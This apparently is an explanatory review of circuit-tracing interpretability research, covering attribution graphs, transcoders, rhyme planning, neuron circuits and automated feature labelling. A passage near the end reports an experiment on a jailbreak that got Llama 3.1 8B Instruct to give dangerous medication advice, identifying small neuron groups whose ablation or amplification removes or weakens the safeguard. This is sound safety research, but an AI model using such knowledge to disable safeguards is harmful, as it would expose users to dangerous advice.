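The graph's nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. A feature that is active at two positions has two nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because their causes can't be traced with this method.

Once the attention patterns and denominators are frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. Everything between one feature's output and another's input is linear, so the influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

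$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J^{\ell}\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J^{\ell}$ carries what the source wrote at layer $\ell$ to the target's layer and position. It adds up every route through the residual stream and the attention heads, with each head's contribution multiplied by its frozen attention weight. Routes through other features are left out, because those features have edges of their own.

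The target's input before the threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 1.5 and receives input from four nodes:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error term | – | – | −0.4 |
| Sum | | | 3.2 |

The sum is above the threshold, so the feature's activation is 3.2. Without "Texas", the sum would be 1.2, which is below the threshold, and the feature would switch off. The edge of 2.0 therefore understates the effect of removing "Texas", because the edges add up to the feature's input, not its activation after the threshold.

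### Pruning by influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues cut it down by estimating how much each node influences the output along all paths. They replace each edge with its absolute value and divide by the total for the target, so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

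$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

In the invented example, the absolute values sum to 4.0, so "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "say Austin" and "Dallas" supplies 0.1. Suppose the Austin logit gets 0.6 of its input from "say Austin", 0.2 directly from "Texas" and 0.2 directly from "say a capital", and "Dallas" supplies 0.7 of the input to "Texas". The influence of "Texas" on the logit is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the influence of "Dallas" is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.41. Direct logit attribution would assign "Dallas" no influence because it has no direct edge to the logit.

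The pruning algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80 per cent of the total influence, then keeps the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The researchers chose these thresholds by hand as a compromise. On one acronym prompt, lowering the threshold from 95 per cent to the default reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55, and the score for how much of the important nodes' input the graph explained fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

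Because influence is calculated from absolute values, a node that strongly suppresses the answer counts as influential, which is useful, but two paths that cancel each other also both count in full. Researchers can use influence to decide where to look, but they still need the signed edges to see what a node does.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". A person would answer this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. A model could instead have memorised that Dallas and Austin go together in sentences like this one.

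The researchers first worked out what the features in the graph represent by looking at the texts on which each feature was active, the tokens it promoted or suppressed, and the features it was connected to. Early features tend to respond to particular words and late ones tend to promote particular words, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are harder. For instance, one of the Texas features responded to text about law and government in Texas, but only its connection to Texas mattered for this prompt.

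The researchers then grouped features with similar roles into supernodes. In an earlier example, where a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

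In the Dallas graph, features for the word "capital" promoted a group of "say a capital" features, and features for "Dallas" promoted a "Texas" group. Both "Texas" and "say a capital" then promoted "say Austin", which raised the logit of "Austin", and both also had direct edges to that logit. Besides this two-step route, the graph contained a shortcut, with positive edges running directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. The model apparently used both reasoning and association on the same prompt.

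### Suppressing a group or swapping it

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph on Haiku itself. They finalized their labels and groups before measuring any effects. To suppress a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their original activations and ran the rest of the model.

Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" itself led Haiku to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

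For a more demanding test, the researchers built another graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" group on the original prompt and activated the "California" group instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because Dallas was still in the prompt. The result shows that the model could use the state as an intermediate step, but not how much the shortcut contributed without intervention. Similar swaps worked for some places that were not US states, but the replacement features had to be activated more strongly.

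Choosing where to intervene is complicated because a CLT feature writes to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching, which calculates the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, holds them fixed, and lets the model run normally after that range. This avoids counting a feature's effect twice, but some predictions are then guaranteed to hold, because a feature that reads from within the range has to respond to the intervention as its direct edge in the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the model's final answer as the most important evidence.

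The strength of the interventions is another reason for caution. To change the output, the researchers often had to push features well below zero or inject them at several times their usual activation. In one experiment, they replaced "antonym" features with "synonym" features at six times their normal strength, though about four times was enough to change the output. They suspect the chosen features capture only part of the mechanism, so a larger push compensates for the missing parts. A strong enough push might also affect the output by a route the model doesn't normally use.

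### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known attribution graph comes from a rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model Haiku the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break after "grab it". There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for rhymes with that sound, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the second line began. The "rabbit" features then promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the line. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features also promoted a group of features used for comparisons, so the planned ending seemed to influence the words leading up to it as well.

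Interventions supported this account. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. When the researchers suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature, the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break, out of all the positions they tried. They also injected either "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the line ended with the injected word. Some of the new lines no longer rhymed, so the features could override the rhyme as well as help produce it. For example, after a first line ending in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

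Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The graphs can't show whether the model didn't plan the other endings or the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lacked the necessary features.

Later researchers tried to define planning more strictly. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires an internal representation of a future token that is active at an earlier position and influences all the tokens leading up to that future token. A representation doesn't qualify if suppressing it changes only the last word. *What's the plan?* (2026) proposes measures that don't need a graph. One counts how often a line ends in a new rhyme after researchers steer the model towards it. Another has a model regenerate the last word of a line written under steering. If the earlier words lead towards the new rhyme, the regenerated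 word should often have that rhyme too.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes two properties of a site, meaning a position and layer in the model. A site is compatible with planning if a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can decode the future rhyme from it substantially better than from other positions. It is causally active only if replacing its state with one from a poem with a different rhyme redirects the output to that rhyme. A model may carry information about the coming rhyme at the line break without using it there, and a probe alone can't show whether the information is used. The "green" experiment is also a causal test, but it changed selected features rather than the whole state.

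Other models do not necessarily plan rhymes as Haiku does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoders to trace up to 100 successful couplets for each model it studied. Larger models had an interpretable rhyming circuit, but they began the second line with little planning. In one couplet by the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, features that represent nearing the end of a line of poetry became active about halfway through the second line and stayed active until the model produced the rhyme. These features signal that a rhyme is due soon, but they do not show that the model has already chosen a particular word. The comparison with Haiku is loose, because both the models and the transcoders differ. Still, a model's ability to rhyme is not in itself evidence that it chose the rhyming word at the line break.

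### Features or neurons

Building these graphs requires a trained transcoder, and training one can take a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI training. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours.

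Other researchers can avoid much of this work by sharing transcoders. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a public library for open-weight models that was developed with the research group Decode. The library takes a model with trained transcoders, calculates its attribution graph, displays it for labelling and lets users test it by changing features. Neuronpedia hosts the interface and has published replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

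Before attribution graphs, Marks and colleagues built sparse feature circuits from features learned by sparse autoencoders. They selected the features with the largest estimated effect on a task and included the autoencoder's error as a possible node. They also created a benchmark on subject-verb agreement, where, for example, a model given "The athlete that the managers" should prefer "like" to "likes". Like most later researchers, they assumed that individual neurons were a poor basis for small circuits.

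*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) challenged this assumption. It argued that earlier comparisons had used the wrong numbers. An MLP layer calculates its neurons' activations, then mixes them into an output vector. Researchers had treated the entries of that vector as the neurons, even though the nonlinear function acts on the activations before they are mixed. On the agreement benchmark in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

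A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. Marks and colleagues had used integrated gradients, as ACC++ does, but between a neuron's values on two prompts. Arora and colleagues approximated this with ten points, each of which needed a separate backward pass through the model. Their alternative, RelP, needs only one:

$$\text{RelP}_v = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{replacement}}}{\partial v}$$

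Here $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are the neuron's activations on the original prompt and on an altered prompt, such as one with a singular subject instead of a plural one. The measure $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. The gradient comes from a replacement model that freezes attention patterns, normalisation denominators and part of the neurons' nonlinear function, much as in an attribution graph. But this replacement model keeps the original neurons, so it needs no transcoder and has no reconstruction error.

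RelP also has to handle multiplication, because each neuron in Llama 3 multiplies two inputs. For 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each input by its gradient gives 6 for each, which adds up to 12, twice the actual product. RelP therefore halves the gradient, giving each input a credit of 3.

Arora and colleagues selected neurons using 300 pairs of prompts for each of four sentence types and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. They mean-ablated everything outside a circuit in the original model and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb as strongly. They also ablated the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared. Circuits of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both tests, and the neuron circuits were about as small as those made of autoencoder features. Keeping 10 per cent of the candidate connections between neurons preserved over 80 per cent of the behaviour.

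The researchers also revisited the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used RelP to identify 257 neurons, after excluding 12 others by hand from all their circuits. From the 257, they picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions, which fell into six groups like those in Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made it name capitals of other states.

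The resemblance to Haiku partly reflects how the researchers chose the neurons. They already knew the groups from Lindsey and colleagues, and they left out more than nine tenths of the circuit. Some labels were also imprecise. One "Dallas" neuron responded mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promoted words ending in "un".

The evidence for one "say a capital" neuron was stronger because it covered 50 questions about state capitals. When the researchers turned this neuron down, the model's top answer changed from the capital to the state for most of them, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

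A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues also tested neurons, ignoring those with low activations, and found that transcoder features did substantially better on automated measures of interpretability. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison did not apply the full tracing method to neurons, but concede that their own circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Using neurons avoids training a transcoder and the error it introduces, but leaves people with more work to describe the circuit's components.

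### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those examples they described only a small part of the mechanism. When the method worked, an experienced researcher could usually understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but needed more time for interventions.

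Reconstruction error is one reason for the failures. The largest CLTs had a normalised error of 21.7 per cent for Haiku and 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model, but the error can be much worse than average in some cases. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, which it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features for refusal. Such text is unlike most of the CLT's training data. This seriously limits the use of the graphs to study attacks, which often involve unusual text.

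When attention patterns are frozen, the graph leaves out other mechanisms completely, as on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. On prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the "antonym" features appeared to act by changing where heads attended, so the graph lacked a central step in the calculation. QK attributions were introduced to address this problem.

A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Haiku, "can't answer" features were active by default on questions, and features for familiar people suppressed them. To explain why the model invents a fact, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph doesn't include those features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", a method that requires the researcher to have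 some idea of what to compare.

Generalising from one prompt is difficult too, because features are often narrower than their labels. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger CLTs had even narrower features. A supernode labelled "say during" might therefore consist of different features on every prompt.

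Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the resulting changes in later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a useful guide to which effects will be large. They then made the same interventions in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Predictions about long chains of features are therefore much less reliable than predictions about adjacent steps.

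### Is a graph an explanation of the computation?

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that explanations of attribution graphs "are not explanations of computational graphs". An attribution graph records how much each part contributed on one prompt, whereas a computational graph specifies the operations that produce the output. Different operations can produce the same attribution edges. For example, under RelP, a unit that multiplies 2 by 3 receives two edges of 3, and so does a unit that adds 3 and 3. If the first input doubles, the multiplying unit gives 12 and the adding unit gives 9, but a researcher could not tell from the original edges which result to expect.

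Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a transcoder's features are hard to relate to the weights and nonlinear functions that do the calculation in the original model, because the transcoder approximates an MLP layer with functions of a different form. As a result, they say, researchers can't easily tell which weights to edit to change a mechanism in a predictable way, or predict what the mechanism will do on a different kind of text.

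Lindsey and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection a year earlier. They presented their graphs as hypotheses and tested them by intervening on the original model. Haiku's own later layers produced the answer "Sacramento" after the swap, so the result can't be a property of the replacement model alone. This is good evidence for broad claims, such as the claim that the model represents the state before naming its capital.

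The intervention experiments are much weaker evidence for the individual edges in the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effects, and chose the layers where the effect was largest. They also kept attention patterns frozen during the interventions, so the results could not show whether a feature normally acts by changing where heads attend. The graphs' predictions are far more detailed than such experiments can test.

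Interventions on one prompt also leave the two practical problems unsolved. The Sacramento result doesn't identify the weights that connect Texas with Austin, or show whether the same features would matter if the question came in a longer text. Ameisen and colleagues say that circuit research should aim for connections that hold on every input, and that their own graphs are valid only locally. Bushnaq and colleagues try to get closer to this goal by dividing up the model's weights directly. They also draw attribution graphs between the resulting parts, which removes the mismatch between a transcoder and the original layer, but a general account of the computation still has to be worked out from contributions on particular prompts.

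## Can the grouping and naming of features be automated?

Labelling the features in an attribution graph and grouping them into supernodes can take an experienced researcher an hour or two. In 2026 several teams automated both steps using language models. Language models easily produce labels that sound right but may be wrong, so these teams also needed a way to score the labels.

### Scoring a description by its predictions

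The usual method comes from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, published in 2023 by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI. One language model, the explainer, writes a description of a component. Another, the simulator, uses the description to predict how the component will behave on some text. Arora and colleagues note that researchers still use this method, typically giving the explainer the texts on which the component is most active.

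A common measure of the match is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations and near 0 when they are unrelated. In an invented example, a neuron reads "from Lyon to Turin daily", and a simulator makes predictions from two candidate descriptions:

| Token | Real activation | "City names" | "French city names" |
|---|---|---|---|
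| from | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lyon | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turin | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| daily | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 0.98 | 0.75 |

"City names" gets the higher score, 0.98, but "capitalised words" would lead to the same predictions and the same score. Only a text with other capitalised words, such as people's names, could distinguish the two descriptions, so a score depends on the choice of texts as well as on the description.

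### Distant causes and effects

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text around the tokens where it is most active and at the output tokens it would directly promote. Arora and colleagues call this locality bias, because it assumes that a feature's causes and effects are close to the token where it is active. In April 2026 they published ADAG, an automated pipeline that does not make this assumption.

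ADAG uses RelP to find a circuit of MLP neurons. It then calculates an attribution profile for each neuron on each prompt, which consists of two lists:

$$\text{Attr}_i(f) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial a_f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j(f) = a_f\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial a_f}$$

Here $a_f$ is the activation of neuron $f$, $x_i$ is the embedding of the prompt's token $i$, and $\ell_j$ is the logit of a possible next token $j$. The input list shows how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token in the prompt. The output list shows how much the neuron adds to the logit of each likely next token (five by default), including effects through later layers that direct logit attribution would miss.

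To find out how far away causes tend to be, Arora and colleagues chose 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and collected the web passages on which each was most active. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. They also looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the next token's logit. In the first layer, this neuron was at an earlier position more than half the time, though effects were more local in later layers. A label based on nearby text could therefore miss what an early neuron does or what a late neuron responds to.

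These profiles are incomplete, too. In later layers, most of the attribution went to the marker at the start of the text. Arora and colleagues exclude this marker from the profiles and suspect that heads attend to it by default. RelP also omits influence through queries and keys, so it doesn't count a neuron's effect on where a head attends.

### Grouping neurons by their profiles

Two neurons belong in the same supernode if they respond to the same parts of the prompt and have the same effect on the answer. ADAG measures the input similarity $p$ and the output similarity $q$ with cosine similarity, sets negative values to zero, and combines the two in a harmonic mean, $2pq/(p+q)$. If $p$ is 0.9, the result is 0.85 when $q$ is 0.8 and 0.18 when $q$ is 0.1. An ordinary average would be 0.5 in the second case. If the neurons push the answer in opposite directions, the result is zero.

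ADAG averages these values over the prompts on which both neurons are in the circuit, then applies spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that splits a network of similarities into tightly connected groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups.

Arora and colleagues wanted to group similar neurons without creating one huge group or grouping neurons that work against each other. They tested the algorithm on questions about US state capitals. With 64 groups, practically no pair of neurons within a group had opposite effects on every candidate answer, compared with 10 to 23 per cent of pairs when they ran three standard clustering algorithms on the raw profiles. However, the groups were not sharply separated. They scored 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where values near 0 mean that groups overlap.

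### How the labels compare with a person's

ADAG writes separate descriptions of what activates a group and what the group does to the output. A small model that Arora and colleagues' institute had trained for this task writes the input description from prompts with the most important tokens marked. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the output description from a list of candidate next tokens, each with a number from −10 to 10 showing how strongly the group suppresses or promotes it. ADAG generates several candidate descriptions, and a simulator tries to recover the numbers from each one. ADAG keeps the description whose simulated numbers correlate best with the actual ones. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the input and output descriptions into a short label.

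Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with those of an expert annotator on eight groups that people had picked out by hand for the Dallas question. The annotator saw the same examples as the language model. For inputs, the mean correlations were nearly equal, at 0.774 for the language model and 0.779 for the annotator. For outputs, the language model scored 0.812 and the annotator 0.648.

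The comparison favored the model, because its result for each group was the best of 20 attempts, as selected by the simulator. The simulator also scored the output descriptions on the same prompts the explainer had read, and Claude Haiku was both explainer and simulator, so it may have been good at interpreting its own wording. The averages also hide large differences between the person and the model. On the inputs of "say Austin", the person scored 0.665 and the model 0.437, while on the outputs of "state" the person scored 0.477 and the model 0.810. The results show that the model can write descriptions the simulator can use, at least for groups that people had already found meaningful.

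### Do the labels predict what a group does?

A label should also indicate what will happen if someone changes the group's activations. Arora and colleagues ran the whole pipeline on the capitals questions and set the activations of one group at a time to zero. On the Dallas question, the model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Zeroing the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 per cent. Zeroing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Zeroing a group labelled as suppressing southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4 per cent, and all three changes fit the groups' labels.

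The results were less clear for other questions. With the group "Los Angeles California" removed, the model still gave "Sacramento" 89.1 per cent. On a question whose answer was Atlanta, removing "Georgia Savannah" left "Georgia" as the top answer with 75.8 per cent. These labels may correctly describe what the groups respond to, but they don't show whether the model depends on the groups to identify the state. Arora and colleagues also label the same numbered group "not[factual city answers]" in one table and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in another.

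Arora and colleagues then applied ADAG to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer it was trained to avoid. This one led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about medication. Earlier researchers had written 150 variants of the prompt, with success rates from zero to almost 90 per cent. ADAG sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups. Arora and colleagues turned each group off or doubled its activations on the original prompt, generated 50 responses for each setting, and used Claude Haiku to classify the advice as harmful or not. Claude Haiku classified 28 per cent of the responses as harmful when no group was changed.

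| Group's label | Harmful responses with group off | Harmful responses with group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Turning off "Pills safety redirect", a group of only 13 neurons, removes a safeguard, as its label suggests. The jailbreak also tended to fail on the variants where this group was more active, which supports the view that it acts as a safeguard. "Ridiculous-to-introductory" responds to a single word in the prompt that is unrelated to medicine, so a person looking for the cause of the dangerous advice might not have thought to check that word.

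Two of the other labels suggest the opposite of what happened. Turning off "medication safety deflection" produced no harmful advice, though its name suggests it would produce more, and turning off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful advice. One likely reason is that ADAG measured each group's effect on the first token of the response, while the judge read the whole response. A group can promote a cautious opening and still help the model comply with the request. Arora and colleagues think something like this is true of "urgent medication reminders", which seems to support following instructions in general.

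### Having a language model sort the descriptions

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler approach without attribution profiles or clustering. They used graphs of transcoder features in Gemma-2 2B. GPT-5 mini described each feature from five texts that activate it and from the tokens it promotes and suppresses. It then grouped the descriptions in three stages:

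1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the model's three most likely answers, and proposes named groups.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50. It adds each to a group or leaves it out, and only rarely creates a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merges groups that mean the same thing, moves misplaced features and drops groups that have nothing to do with the prompt.

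Its instructions are to keep features that represent a thing separate from features that promote the word for that thing, so "Texas" and "say Texas" remain two groups. Annotating a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and annotating one with about 585 costs about 60 cents.

Patel and colleagues compared the pipeline's groups with human annotations of 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the group's one member out of ten features. It succeeded 66.6 per cent of the time for human groups, 80.8 per cent for the pipeline's groups and 22.1 per cent for random groups. The pipeline's score comes from sorting only the top 50 features, which gives groups of similar size. In another test, the language model had to recognise texts that activate a group's features, and the human and automated groups scored about the same.

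The first test favours groups whose members have similar descriptions, and the pipeline forms its groups by that same similarity. A person may also group features because they occur at the same point in the graph or affect the same part of it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline ignores layers, positions and edges. A lower score for the human groups therefore doesn't mean that people understood the circuit less well.

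The capitals questions were a more direct test, because researchers already know that models often identify the state or country before naming its capital. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions, half about US states and half about other countries. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. It missed suitable features in the graphs for two others, and the graph for the last contained none. GPT-5 mini could have guessed from the prompt that a "Texas" group should be there, although it was instructed to name groups only from the features' descriptions. Interventions supported the labels. Suppressing the intermediate group lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling the group raised it, even on questions the model had got wrong.

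Automated annotation also lets researchers search for mechanisms nobody has thought of. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for unfinished passages from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was. They read only the ten most promising themselves and found two interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the passage had not mentioned water. A longer completion continued with "of the Flathead River", so the model may have been anticipating the river's name. In the other, groups for several categories of Academy Award competed to complete "Best". Both are hypotheses that would need interventions to test.

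The method failed on arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues had found that a model adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for about 200 additions and obtained 1,885 groups, but only 12 had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most groups were named after tokens in the prompt, such as "plus sign", and others had vague names such as "year digits". Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, a language model picked the right member of a group 87 per cent of the time. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure a group's coherence but don't show whether it reveals anything important about the computation.

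### Testing groups with probe prompts

Label scores can also be high for features from a network that has learned nothing. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites a study in which autoencoder features from transformers with random weights got label scores similar to those from trained transformers. Features from a random network can still respond consistently to particular words. Birardi and Paulo therefore judge their groups of features by the effects of intervening on them.

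One pipeline groups features by how they respond to a few new prompts. For the Dallas question, a language model picks out the important concepts and writes four or five short probe prompts about them, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". The pipeline then records the token where each feature in the graph is most active on each probe, and fixed rules assign the feature one of four roles. A feature that always peaks on the same content word represents that word. A feature that peaks on several related words represents a broader concept, and a feature that is active across the whole prompt represents a relationship. A "say X" feature peaks on function words, such as "is" or "the", just before X.

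For example, the pipeline labelled one feature "say capital" because the word "capital" tended to follow its peaks on the probes. The feature peaked on "is" at the end of the Dallas question, which alone might have suggested a detector for that word, but on the probes it also peaked on "the" and "as". A researcher can check which rule produced a label, but this is harder when a language model assigns the groups. However, Birardi and Paulo set the thresholds by hand on pilot examples and did not test how much the results depend on them.

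They tested the groups by swapping one answer for another in Gemma-2 2B. For a swap from Indiana to Minnesota, they suppressed the groups for the Indiana question, amplified those for the Minnesota question and checked whether the model named Minnesota's capital. They compared this with two controls. One used random features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer. The other used the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence, regardless of what they represented. The table shows how often each kind of swap produced the intended answer:

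| Task | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The controls make this stronger evidence than a label score. The groups contain features relevant to the intended answer, and neither the number of features nor their total influence can explain the difference. However, the labelled groups had more chances to succeed, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each swap and counted the best one. They adjusted the intervention strength for all three methods.

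One set of swaps also allowed a comparison with groups made by a person. With Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as starting points, the automatic groups redirected the answer to Austin in 40 cases and the human groups in 38. The automatic groups cover far more of the graph, with 458 features in eight groups compared with 21 in five, so on these swaps the person got almost the same control from far fewer features.

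A successful swap doesn't show that the model normally uses the intermediate step. Some of the successful swaps amplified features for the answer itself, which would promote "Austin" however the model usually reaches it. Birardi and Paulo don't claim to have identified the full mechanism. They found that in three of the four tasks, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. A lower probability for the original answer is therefore weak evidence for a label unless it is compared with the effect of random features. Redirecting the model to a particular new answer is stronger evidence because it is much less likely to happen by accident.

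### Does each neuron have one main job?

All these methods need to start with units that someone can describe. When Patel and colleagues reran their pipeline on Gemma's MLP neurons, it grouped only 21.6 per cent of them, compared with 60.2 per cent of transcoder features. On a question about Burlington, it found no group for Vermont among the neurons. They took this as a sign that many neurons lack a clear concept. However, the pipeline also leaves out features irrelevant to the prompt, and they gave it about 150 neurons per graph but only about 45 transcoder features. Some of the difference may therefore come from including less important neurons.

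In an essay of 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers believe. According to excerpts in the newsletter thezvi, he estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is presumably one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many recent language models can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others, and Patel and colleagues likewise wrote a separate description for each sign.

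Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, apparently the one he and his co-authors described in *Zoom In* as responding to several unrelated things. He now thinks it detects V-shaped outlines. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way. The new description makes predictions about images outside the original set, which counts in its favour, but it would also have to explain the response to cat legs that Olah and colleagues reported.

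Cammarata thinks neurons acquire such mixtures through what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron might first detect "iy", then extend to "diy", and then respond to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". In superposition, by contrast, the things that share a neuron are unrelated.

The 90 per cent measures something different from the 1.7 per cent figure from 2023 with which some readers compared it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* explains that the earlier figure was the share of GPT-2 XL neurons that Cammarata had managed to interpret while at OpenAI, where he worked on the explainer-simulator project. That project judged a description by how well it predicted activations. The new audit covers a larger and more recent model, uses better tools, counts each sign separately and tests whether a unit has one main job. A neuron that responds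 to cities when positive and to verbs when negative could count as two clear poles in the new audit, but a description of only cities or only verbs would fit the whole neuron badly.

A closer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now estimates that about 70 per cent of neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. The random error is only about 4 percentage points either way. But the standard has still changed, so we don't know how much of the increase comes from better explanations. "Deals with pointed shapes" could fairly summarize what a neuron mainly does and still predict its activations poorly.

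Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look like mixtures. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but not "a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He is also concerned that even if researchers can describe much of what a neuron does, they can't easily guarantee that the description is complete. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron.

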